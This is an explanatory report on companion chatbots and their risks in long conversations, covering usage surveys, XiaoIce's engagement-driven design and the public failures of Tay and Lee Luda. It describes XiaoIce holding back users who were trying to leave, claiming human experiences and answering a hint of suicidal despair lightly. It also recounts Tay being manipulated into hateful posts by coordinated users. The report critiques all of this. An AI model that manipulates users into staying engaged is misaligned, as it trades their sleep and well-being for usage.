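# Companion chatbots used by millions: behaviour in long conversations and risks to users

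## Companion chatbots, long conversations and the terms used to study them

A companion chatbot is a program designed or mainly used for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. The best-known products sold for this purpose are Replika, which gives each user an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI, where users choose from many characters or write their own. Microsoft released an earlier one, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, called it the most widely deployed "social chatbot", a kind of program meant to meet people's needs for communication, affection and belonging. They contrasted social chatbots with earlier programs built for chitchat or for passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its typed answers.

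An open-domain chatbot is meant to talk about anything, unlike a program that only books flights or resets passwords. The term "companion" describes a chatbot's relationship with the user, so a chatbot can be both, as XiaoIce was. ChatGPT is open-domain by design but a companion only for some of the people who use it.

The glossary of *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, defines a companion chatbot as one designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction. This narrow definition excludes ChatGPT. The commission argues that lawmakers should not rely on it, and presents strong evidence that it would miss most use of chatbots for companionship or emotional support. In a 2025 British survey of companion users aged 13 to 17, 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred companion. The UK's AI Security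 Institute found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

The distinction between general assistants and companion products is still somewhat useful. JCOTS also cites a study that found general assistants responded appropriately to adolescents in a mental health emergency more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion products. General assistants count as companions when people use them that way, but a result from Replika may not hold for ChatGPT, or vice versa.

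### How a chatbot makes a reply

Older systems mostly chose their replies from a large store of exchanges that the operator had collected, each a message and the reply somebody had once given to it. When a user typed something, the program searched the store for similar messages, scored their replies for how well they fitted the user's message and the last few turns, and sent the highest-scoring one. XiaoIce worked partly in this way. Such a system can send only sentences already in its store, which limits how far it can go along with a user's private story but lets the operator inspect and clean the store.

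A large language model composes its reply instead. From a vast body of text it has learned to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in any passage. Before each reply, the app assembles one long text, called the context. It usually contains the company's instructions, any stored notes about the user, the conversation so far and the new message. The model reads all of this, picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If C is the context and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

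P(w₁, …, wₙ | C) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At the next turn the procedure starts again with a longer C, which includes the chatbot's last reply. The model normally does not change between turns, so any continuity the user notices comes from the text. A pet name or a false claim from an hour ago therefore still affects the probability of every later word.

The context has a maximum length. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, wrote in the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing that its M1 model could handle up to a million tokens, the length of several long novels. Many products allow far less, and when a conversation exceeds the limit, the app has to drop or summarise the oldest turns. To carry information between sessions, apps also keep a memory of facts or summaries outside the conversation and copy them back into the context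 when they seem relevant. A user may feel remembered by a friend, but the memory can fail abruptly if the app saves the wrong detail or does not retrieve the right one.

The persona is the character that designers or users instruct the chatbot to present. On a character platform, it may be little more than a written description placed at the start of the context. Makers of general assistants also give them personas, largely through training. According to JCOTS, Anthropic describes training its assistant Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, but does not want them to mistake the relationship for more than it is.

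Much of that training uses human ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company then adjusts the chatbot so that this model scores its replies higher. Raters often like being agreed with, so the method can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests.

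This technique differs from optimising for engagement, although JCOTS describes it that way. A rater's preference for one reply over another does not show that they would talk for longer or come back. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's behaviour so that people talk longer or return more often, and it requires different data, such as session lengths or return visits. A company may well have a motive to collect such data, because an app that relies on advertising earns more when people keep using it. By MiniMax's figures, advertising brought in about 60% of the revenue of Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, in the first nine months of 2025.

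### Two meanings of "long"

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A session is a continuous conversation that ends when the user leaves, a time limit runs out or the app resets. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and Gao (2018) reported an average of 23 conversation-turns per session (CPS), the measure they optimised. By this measure, a long conversation has many turns in one session.

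The other sense is months of repeated use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, on average a year apart. It measured how far the chatbot had become part of everyday life, how far people used it or saw it as a companion, and how much they told it about themselves, rather than the number of turns.

A long relationship with a chatbot need not include any long conversations. One user might chat for five minutes every night for a year, while another exchanges a thousand turns in a single weekend. The risks may differ too, because the weekend fills the context with one unbroken exchange, while the year leaves time for habits to form and friendships to lapse. Company figures often do not separate the two patterns. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports the chief executive of Character.AI as saying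 that users spend an average of 80 minutes a day on the service, which could be one long session or a dozen short visits.

### Drift, dependence and displacement

Drift is a change in a chatbot's behaviour, away from what its makers intended, as a conversation grows longer. One reason is that the accumulated exchange comes to outweigh the original instructions. JCOTS uses "relational drift" to mean a change in how people use a chatbot, which can happen even if the chatbot behaves exactly as designed. The term comes from a six-month interview-style study whose participants began with practical tasks and gradually developed intimacy with the chatbot. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot take turns strengthening a false belief.

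Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot for emotional support so much that its absence causes distress. Problematic use is broader and resembles addiction, with loss of control, preoccupation and harm to other parts of life. A person can have either one without the other. For example, a student may lose whole nights to role-play with characters they would not miss. A widower who talks to a chatbot for only ten minutes a day may be distraught when the service goes down.

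Researchers measure both with questionnaires. Respondents rate a series of statements or questions, and the researchers add up the answers to give each person a score. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, used a typical item in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. It asked those who used AI how hard it would be to stop for a month, with four answers from "not hard at all" to "very hard". Twenty percent said somewhat or very hard, as did 42% of daily users.

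That item measures expected difficulty in stopping, which is closest to the loss of control in problematic use. It does not distinguish between reasons for that difficulty, so a child who dreads homework without AI gives the same answer as one who would miss a confidant. An item for emotional dependence has to name the feeling. Common Sense Media included such a question in earlier research on phones and the internet, where 18% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they often felt restless, frustrated or irritated without access. The same question about a companion would come much closer to the definition, but one answer would still be only a sign of dependence and far from enough for a diagnosis.

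Displacement occurs when time with a chatbot replaces time with other people. It is hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much time they spent with others in person, which is a sensible measure, but a low figure could mean either that the chatbot replaced time with others or that participants used it during time they already spent alone.

### How many people use them

User numbers for these products are large but hard to compare because companies count different things. The figures below for Replika and Character.AI come from Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, which is investment research and the weakest source of the group.

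| System | Figure | Date | What "user" means | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | More than 660 million | 2014 to 2018 | "Active users" the system had talked with since launch, added up | Zhou and colleagues |
| Replika | About 2 million | Early 2024 | Active in a month | Sacra |
| Character.AI | About 20 million | Early 2024 | Active in a month | Sacra |
| Talkie/Xingye | 20.1 million | Monthly average, January to September 2025 | Devices or web accounts active in a month | MiniMax |
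| Talkie/Xingye | 147.1 million | Up to 30 September 2025 | Devices ever activated, plus any web accounts | MiniMax |
| ChatGPT | 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 | March 2026 | Named it as the AI they used most, for any purpose | Common Sense Media |

In the two rows for Talkie and Xingye, the running total is about seven times the monthly figure. XiaoIce's 660 million is also a running total, so it should not be compared directly with Character.AI's 20 million. MiniMax adds that one person may hold several accounts. Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026) gives a newer total for the company of more than 300 million individual users by August 2026. That total covers all its products, including a video generator, so it does not show how many people use the companion apps.

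Most people use ChatGPT for things other than companionship, so surveys are a better measure of companionship use than its total number of users. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to Pew Research Center figures that JCOTS cites.

Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship range from 12% to 72%, mostly because the surveys worded their questions differently. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly, at least a few times a month. Its definition of an AI companion included ChatGPT or Claude used "as companions". Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025 about particular uses, and 16% said they had used a chatbot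 for casual conversation. In the same study, 12% had used one for emotional support or advice, as Silberling (2026) reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

Later surveys give figures in between. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 37% of young AI users, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed, had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. In the most recent survey, Gallup found that 33% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. These users also reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether the loneliness came first (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

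Other recent figures are easy to misread because they cover AI use in general. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 77% of American teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, yet only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026) gave a combined figure of four in five teenagers for the two purposes, so it is unclear how many used AI only for schoolwork. Overall, about a third of young people seem to have tried AI for company or personal talk, and a smaller group seems to rely on it, though estimates of that group's size depend on the question asked.

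### What each kind of evidence can answer

Company records of deployed systems cover millions of conversations, but researchers see only the measures the company chose to publish. Public failures and court cases show that something can happen but not how often, though lawsuits sometimes make private chats and internal documents public. Researchers can pose as users to test how a live product currently responds to a particular disclosure. With simulated users, which are scripted or played by a model, they can run the same long conversation hundreds of times and change one thing, but real people may not talk that way. Real chat logs avoid this problem but tend to come from unusual volunteers. One collection that JCOTS describes holds more than 390,000 messages from 19 people, all of whom reported serious harm, so it can show how such conversations go but not how common they are. Testing whether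 a chatbot causes a change in its users requires randomised trials, which rarely last more than a few weeks. Surveys can follow people for months, but participants decide for themselves how much to chat, and many drop out: of the 1,182 people whom Zhang and colleagues first surveyed, 439 answered the second time. When a company limits or withdraws a companion, users' reactions show how attached they had become, and researchers could not ethically arrange such a change themselves.

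## XiaoIce: how it was built for long conversations and what its logs showed

Microsoft published more about XiaoIce than most companies have about their companion chatbots, including its architecture, its main measure of success and long excerpts from users' chats. XiaoIce began as a research experiment. Vanian (2016), in *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions*, quoted the company's head of research, Peter Lee, who said Microsoft created it to better "understand the semantics and intent of what people mean". In later papers, the team described a more personal goal, which was to build a companion with which people would form long-term emotional connections. Its persona was an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

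### Conversation as a series of decisions

Zhou and colleagues treated a chat as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices when the results are uncertain. The model has four parts:

- a set of states s, each describing the conversation so far
- a set of actions a, the things XiaoIce can do next
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, which here depends on how the user reacts
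- a reward r after each action

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from earlier in the conversation that still matters. A policy π is a rule that picks an action a = π(s) in every state s. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where T is the number of turns.

XiaoIce's reward came from users' responses, and the stated aim was to maximise expected CPS (turns per session). The simplest way to connect the two is to give one point per turn. The total reward is then the number of turns, T, and the best policy is the one that makes conversations longest on average.

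XiaoIce chose its replies at two levels. The top level picked one of 230 skills, such as general chat, comforting, recommending songs or reporting the weather. That skill then picked the replies until it finished or another skill took over. In one published example, a casual chat turned to music at turn 4, led to a song at turn 15 and ended with an offer to help with concert tickets.

In practice the system was less automatic than its mathematical description, because engineers wrote many of the top-level rules by hand. Plain text went to a module called Core Chat, a picture went to the image-commenting skill, and extremely negative sentiment could trigger the comforting skill. Zhou and colleagues left reinforcement learning across the whole system to future work, because they could not yet model what people find rewarding in a conversation. Engagement shaped XiaoIce indirectly, through the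 replies that staff labelled as good and the features that did well in tests, rather than through a single algorithm that learned to make chats longer. The team measured "user satisfaction" with individual skills by how many people used each skill and how often they triggered it.

### One message through the system

One user, a 25-year-old salesman according to his profile, was nervous about a singing competition at work. XiaoIce told him its idol was Ashin, the lead singer of the band Mayday. At turn 11 he wrote, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

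The system first added the message to a working memory, which started empty each session. It then rewrote the message if it didn't make sense by itself. This one did, but in his next message the user said he neither liked nor disliked "him", and the system replaced the pronoun with "Ashin" so that it could search for similar messages about the right person.

Next came two "empathy vectors", which are lists of labels. The first, e_Q, described the user and his message. It recorded the topic (music, Ashin), the intent (a request), a mood that had gone from sad and nervous to neutral, a neutral opinion, and profile details such as his age and job. Trained classifiers filled it in. The second, e_R, described the reply that XiaoIce ought to give: on the same topic, informative, happy and positive, and in character for an 18-year-old girl. The system worked this out from the first vector with rules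 of thumb. Together with the rewritten message Q_c and the context C, the vectors formed the state:

s = (Q_c, C, e_Q, e_R)

Since the message was plain text, it went to Core Chat, which collected possible replies in three ways. It searched a database of message-and-reply pairs for up to 400 candidates. It took up to 400 more from sentences in public lectures and news articles, using a map of related topics so that a question about Beijing could bring up the Great Wall. A neural network also wrote up to 20 replies of its own, one word at a time. To make these fit the user and the persona, the network combined the two empathy vectors into one,

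v = σ(W_Qᵀ e_Q + W_Rᵀ e_R)

where the matrices W_Q and W_R hold weights learned in training and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. It used v again at every word. For the Ashin message, one of its candidates was "why not?"

A ranking model then scored all the candidates (up to 820) on how well they fitted the user's message, the conversation as a whole and the desired empathy vector. For candidates from the database of pairs, the score also depended on how closely the stored message matched the new one. XiaoIce picked at random among the replies that scored above a threshold, so that it didn't always give the same answer. Its reply to the salesman was "Why not? You don't like him?"

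If no candidate reply was good enough, XiaoIce used one written by staff. The team avoided "I don't know" because it tends to end a conversation, and preferred lines such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?"

### What counted as a good reply

The ranking model learned from examples that people had labelled 0, 1 or 2. A 0 meant the reply was likely to end the conversation, a 1 that it would help keep it going, and a 2 that it was empathetic and would "drive the conversation". The scale therefore combined empathy and prolonging the conversation in one score, though a reply can often do both. For example, when a user said they felt stupid, the top-rated reply was that lots of smart people say that about themselves.

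A reply that prolonged the conversation could score higher than one that addressed the user's problem. For a user with a stomach ache, asking whether they had been drinking hot water scored 1, while inviting them to talk to XiaoIce as a distraction scored 2. That is harmless for a mild stomach ache, but a model trained on many such labels could learn that more conversation is the best answer to a problem.

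To train XiaoIce to comment on pictures, the team automatically rated past comments by how often users had followed them up, so it did not need human labels. This is the clearest case of engagement optimisation in XiaoIce's published design. In a live test, the image skill doubled the expected conversation-turns per session (CPS) of dialogues that contained pictures.

Human judges also compared three versions of the text system:

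| Source of candidate replies | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of pairs only | 35.0% | 42.9% | 22.1% | 0.87 |
| Neural network only | 66.6% | 27.3% | 6.1% | 0.40 |
| Both | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% | 1.09 |

The neural network performed poorly on its own, which helps explain why XiaoIce relied so much on stored sentences. Even the combined system failed on nearly a quarter of messages. At that rate, a 23-turn session would contain about five bad replies, which users evidently tolerated. In a separate live test, adding the neural network and the lecture and news sentences to the database of pairs raised Core Chat's expected CPS by only half a turn over two weeks.

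By the time of the paper, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. A tender line sent to one user could later reach thousands of others if it passed filters that checked for personal information, inappropriate content and fit with the persona. In principle, this could also reinforce the system's habits, since a clingy reply that passed the filters could be reused, and each reuse could add another copy to the database.

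This kind of change would build up across users over months, unlike drift within a single long conversation. XiaoIce was less prone to such drift than a language model is, because it mostly reused existing replies and its working memory started empty in each session. Its problem in long conversations was incoherence, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* gives its main technical limitation as "inconsistent personality and responses in long dialogue".

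### From 5 turns to 23

If T₁ to T_N are the numbers of turns in N sessions, then

CPS = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N) / N

Zhou and colleagues reported that XiaoIce's average number of conversation turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 in its first generation to 23 in its fourth, and was still 23 in its sixth. They reported a CPS of 9 for conversations between people. The best systems in Amazon's competition for social chatbots had reached 14.6.

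The comparison with people is hard to interpret. Two friends may stop messaging after four turns because they have agreed where to meet, and then talk all evening in person. XiaoIce could not meet anyone, but it answered within seconds at any hour and never had to leave, so one would expect it to have a higher CPS even if people liked it less than a human partner.

An average also doesn't show how the turns are distributed across sessions. Suppose that 99 sessions have 10 turns each and one has 7,151, the length of XiaoIce's longest recorded text conversation. The average is (99 × 10 + 7,151) / 100, or about 81. If the last session had 1,310 turns instead, the average would be 23, the same as XiaoIce's. One very long session could not have noticeably changed the average across XiaoIce's enormous logs, but a small share of such sessions could have. The median, or the percentage of sessions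 with more than 200 turns, would have shown whether 23 was typical.

Zhou and colleagues reported that XiaoIce had 660 million "active users", but these were subscribers, and a person can subscribe to an account without talking to it. According to Vanian, XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo in 2016, and 15 million of them were chatting with it.

A rough calculation suggests that the typical subscriber talked to XiaoIce very little. By May 2018 the team had collected a little over 30 billion pairs of messages and replies. Divided among 660 million subscribers, that is about 45 turns each, or two average sessions. *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, published that January, put the number of unique users much lower, at 100 million, which would mean about 300 turns each. By either count, XiaoIce probably formed long relationships with only a small minority of its users,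 though that could still be a large number of people.

CPS can miss an important change. When the team tested the empathy module on Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Perhaps the module brought people back more often without making each visit longer. However, these figures show growth over time, not a difference between users with and without the module, so publicity or other new features may have contributed. Zhou and colleagues described expected CPS as a measure of long-term engagement, since a useful skill might shorten today's chat but strengthen the bond later. Yet the formula includes only the length of sessions, not how often people return.

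### The longest conversations

The longest text conversations were extreme. The speeds in the last column follow from the published turns and times.

| Version | Turns | Duration | Turns per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce, China | 7,151 | 29 hours 33 minutes | 4.0 |
| Rinna, Japan | 2,418 | 17 hours 7 minutes | 2.4 |
| Zo, United States | 2,791 | 23 hours 43 minutes | 2.0 |

The longest voice conversation lasted 6 hours and 3 minutes and covered 53 topics. The team checked with the users that they were people and not bots.

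*From Eliza to XiaoIce* presents these records, along with the high CPS, as evidence of XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives. A doctor might read the same table differently, because someone who exchanges four messages a minute for more than 29 hours has missed a night's sleep, unless they dozed off during the session or shared the account. We cannot tell from the log alone whether the session was a stunt, a very good day or a crisis.

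Long chats also had commercial value. When a user seemed hungry, Rinna, the Japanese version, kept the conversation going for a few more turns until it was clear what the user wanted, then sent a coupon from a grocery store. These coupons led to far more purchases than the store's usual advertising.

### Two months with one user, and several good nights

Zhou and colleagues used excerpts from one user's chats over about two months to illustrate a long relationship. In the first session the user tried out XiaoIce's functions and asked whether it was human. XiaoIce answered that the user would find out by chatting more. Within two weeks the user and XiaoIce were discussing a Japanese manga, and by the fourth week the user was asking about love. After seven weeks they talked almost every day. Two weeks later, at session 71, the user was turning to XiaoIce first whenever they needed someone to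 talk to.

Some of XiaoIce's replies encouraged the fiction that it lived like a person. When the user remarked in session 42 that it always answered within seconds, XiaoIce replied that it would do anything for them. When the user told it not to stay up late, it said it would play with its phone for a while. When the user had just been rejected by someone, XiaoIce claimed that the same thing had happened to it that day. A lonely person might find this comforting, and this user knew from the start that XiaoIce was probably a program. The makers chose this relationship as an example, so it shows what they hoped for but is weak evidence of what usually happened.

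In another published chat, which took place after midnight, a woman waiting for a late train wrote that she was exhausted and said good night. XiaoIce replied, "But I am not sleepy yet." She admitted that she wasn't either, and the conversation went on for 31 minutes and 34 turns. When she said good night again, more seriously, XiaoIce answered that it was almost time to say good morning. Later it asked whether she sometimes felt lonely, and she talked about love and her relationships.

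Calling this simple manipulation would be unfair, because XiaoIce also suggested going to bed, and the user kept writing after they had said goodbye. XiaoIce's makers say the user felt much better at the end.

In another long chat, a user said she was going to sleep and XiaoIce replied that it was too cold to sleep. The salesman had also said, "Okay, I am going to bed," and XiaoIce later brought up a new song. Zhou and colleagues explain that it did this because it had detected that he was about to end the conversation, and they quote his message as one of the signs. At least in that case, trying to keep a user who wanted to leave was part of the design. The software that chose topics looked for bland messages such as "OK" and "I see", treated them as signs of boredom, and changed the subject. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* states the general principle: "Social chatbots are designed to keep users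 continuously engaged if possible."

### The makers' warnings and the 30-minute limit

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Zhou and colleagues warned of some dangers that later critics would raise. They asked whether a user should stay in control if she was likely to harm herself by withdrawing from the world and talking only to XiaoIce. They also thought that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, impossible to find in a real person, could give users unrealistic expectations and might lead to addiction after very long use. They wrote that XiaoIce could never replace a human companion and should help people connect with one another.

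XiaoIce's designers chose to leave users in control unless the system detected possible harm. If someone started a long conversation at two in the morning, XiaoIce could suggest going to bed and continuing the next day. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the late-night chat that the XiaoIce paper presents as a success.

They also set a 30-minute timeout for each session to protect users' health by making people in exceptionally long conversations take short breaks. The most likely explanation for the session of more than 29 hours is that it took place before the limit was introduced. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* listed the same records in January 2018 as the longest "single" sessions without mentioning a timeout, and its late-night chat also ran a minute over the limit. Alternatively, the records may combine several sessions separated by short breaks, which would make "single session"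 an imprecise description. Web traffic analysts often count a session as over after 30 minutes of inactivity, but that rule would not force anyone to take a break.

Even if the limit worked as described, it may have had little effect. At four turns a minute, the longest conversation would have become 60 sessions of about 119 turns each. The record would no longer appear in the table, but the person could still have spent most of 29 hours chatting. The limit would not have affected an average session of 23 turns, which would have taken about 6 minutes at that speed, or 21 minutes at the pace of the late-night chat. The length of the break matters more than the timeout, and a daily limit would have addressed the problem more directly.

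Another published chat shows why time-based safeguards are not enough. After some banter about unattainable love, the user asked in Chinese, roughly, "then what is the point of living?" XiaoIce replied that it was not a matter of liking or not liking, and soon afterwards said it was time for bed. The user was probably joking, but a careful friend would have checked. The paper presents this chat as an example of XiaoIce winning a user's trust through humour and empathy.

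### What the logs cannot show

The XiaoIce team never measured users' well-being. Its logs recorded when people talked, what they wrote and when they stopped, along with the software's estimates of their mood. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* mentions users who said they felt more positive and better supported, but people who write to a company with praise are not a random sample, and users who felt worse may have just left.

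The logs also do not show whether users spent less time with other people because of XiaoIce. To find out, the team would have needed to ask users about their sleep, loneliness and social lives, and compare them with similar people who did not have XiaoIce. The team already ran live tests that gave different versions to different users, so it could feasibly have added a questionnaire. Researchers later ran such experiments with other chatbots, including some tuned for engagement.

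### XiaoIce after 2018

Some of XiaoIce's messages caused trouble in China. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men* reports that the chatbot told one user its "Chinese dream" was to move to the United States, and that another user complained it kept sending pictures of scantily dressed women. The messaging app QQ removed XiaoIce in 2017 but later allowed it back. WeChat, the country's largest social app, also removed it, apparently in 2019.

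Cleaning the database had not been enough, even though Microsoft had seen in 2016 what could go wrong with Tay, its English-language chatbot on Twitter. Li Di, who led the XiaoIce team, said the developers responded with "an enormous filter system" that made the bot "dumber" and kept it away from sex and politics. According to Li, the system also checked for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts, and sent supportive messages for several days after a user's break-up.

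Many long-term users felt betrayed by the change. One complained that the company had used them as tools to make XiaoIce smart, and begged it not to take her away. The complaint had some basis, since many of XiaoIce's replies came from conversations with its users.

Sixth Tone also describes users in much more detail than the logs do. Li said that 75% of the Chinese users were male, about 15% were elderly, and most lived in small towns and villages. Ming Xuan, a pseudonym for a young disabled man, said that a message from XiaoIce had stopped him from killing himself. The message, which took five minutes to arrive, promised that XiaoIce would always be there. Liu Taolei started chatting with XiaoIce at 16 and called it his first love. Once, when he had not written as usual, it sent a message saying it was very worried and asking him to get in touch. These interviews show that users could become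 intensely attached to XiaoIce and that some believed it had helped them. They also show the dependence that its makers had warned about, sometimes in the same person.

Microsoft gave up control of XiaoIce in 2020. Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020) reports the 13 July announcement, which named Harry Shum as chairman of the new company and Li as chief executive. Both co-wrote the XiaoIce papers. Microsoft licensed the technology to the company and kept an ownership stake, but GeekWire noted that it did not specify the size. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that the stake was small and that the spin-off would cut the staff by two thirds.

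In August 2020 the new company moved further into romance by letting people create their own virtual partner and choose its name, gender, appearance and personality. Li described these partners as a "rebound" for people who were still looking for a human one, though many users did not see them that way. A year later Chen (2021) found XiaoIce back on WeChat, where users could build a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend and exchange texts, voice messages and photos. Chen reported 150 million users in China alone, while Euronews (2021) still gave the old total of 660 million. Both described Melissa, a human resources manager in Beijing with a virtual boyfriend. She told Chen that therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective, and that unloading her troubles on XiaoIce relieved a lot of pressure.

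The company also sold its technology to businesses for uses such as virtual assistants, financial analysis and content production, and had earned more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) from this by the time of Sixth Tone's report. It raised its first funding as an independent company in November 2020, according to TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di*, and agreed with Microsoft China to develop AI and cloud products for business customers. Li was still chief executive in 2023, when ChatGPT had turned the industry's attention to large language models.

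New Chinese restrictions on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that major technology companies had shut down popular companion services to comply. It is unclear what happened to XiaoIce's virtual partners.

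## Public failures from Tay to Bing

XiaoIce's popularity in China prompted Microsoft to try something similar in the United States. In March 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old woman, and withdrew it within a day because of its racist posts. Lee Luda in South Korea, Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Microsoft's Bing Chat also failed in public over the next seven years. Only Lee Luda was close to a companion product. The others were open-domain chatbots, but companion chatbots are exposed to the same problems.

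### Tay: one day on Twitter

Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay recorded its chats to tailor its language to each person. According to *TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, Tay also used people's replies to refine its model of conversation, so it was supposed to improve the more people talked to it.

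Tay went online on Twitter and several other apps on Wednesday 23 March. Within hours it was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Some posts denied the Holocaust, and some attacked real people.

On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised the next day in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that XiaoIce's success had led Microsoft to build Tay, and that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability within the first 24 hours. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but overlooked this kind of attack.

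Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, so it is unclear how much Tay learned from its attackers. A bot can repeat a user's words without learning anything from them. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, chatbot designers outside Microsoft thought the company should have seen the attack coming. The attack was deliberate, but it could also have been predictable, since Twitter was an obvious place for one.

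Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* gives the date as 30 March).

### Why XiaoIce had fared better

By then XiaoIce had been talking to millions of people for almost two years without a comparable scandal. It differed from Tay in several ways.

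| | Tay | XiaoIce |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Public posts that anyone could read and imitate | Largely one-to-one chats, though it also ran on the public network Weibo |
| Filtering | Filters and user tests before launch | Filters on the replies it stored for reuse |
| Learning from users | Refined its model from people's replies | Reused lines from past conversations if they passed the filters |
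| Legal setting | United States, with few legal limits on offensive speech | China, where the state censors social media |

The public channel is a plausible part of the explanation. Attackers on Twitter could see which tricks worked, copy them and enjoy the audience, while someone who corrupts a private chat mostly spoils their own conversation. However, XiaoIce was also on Weibo, a public platform, so the contrast is less clear.

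Filtering is harder to judge because the XiaoIce team described its filters in 2018, and they may have been weaker two years earlier. Learning from users cannot be the whole difference, since both systems did it. The difference may have been how much each system checked users' messages before reusing them.

The best-known explanation for why XiaoIce did not fail as Tay did is censorship. The Markkula Center quotes Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, who suggested that Chinese controls on speech, and the caution they produce in users, may have protected XiaoIce. Bright presented this as intuition. Censorship would explain why XiaoIce avoided forbidden politics better than it would explain why it avoided sexist abuse, and it did not keep XiaoIce out of political trouble in 2017. Microsoft's account directly supports only one cause, the hostile users. The other explanations are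 conjecture, because nobody ran Tay in private chats or XiaoIce on Twitter.

### Lee Luda: private messages as replies

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In early January, users complained of vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reported that it also gave out people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot that month.

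The personal details came from other people's private chats. Scatter Lab ran two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, where users submitted conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app, to get relationship advice. The company trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. It then put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Lee Luda selected its replies.

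XiaoIce also drew replies from a store of real messages, but its makers filtered out personal information. Without such a filter, a chatbot can repeat a stranger's address word for word. Reusing real messages may also explain some of the hateful replies, since a harmless message can become hateful in a different conversation. For example, "I can't stand them" might come from a couple's chat about mosquitoes and be reused to answer a question about a minority. This is a guess, and users may also have provoked some of the replies on purpose.

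The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2021 and ruled on 28 April. Scatter Lab had relied on a line about "New Service Development" in the terms users accepted at login. The commission decided that accepting those terms was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed that their chats would be used for a chatbot. It also found that the company had published 1,431 messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without removing details such as first names and locations.

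The company had to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won. The total comes to about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 users. The commission was applying a privacy law, so it penalised the company for its use of data and not for the chatbot's hateful replies.

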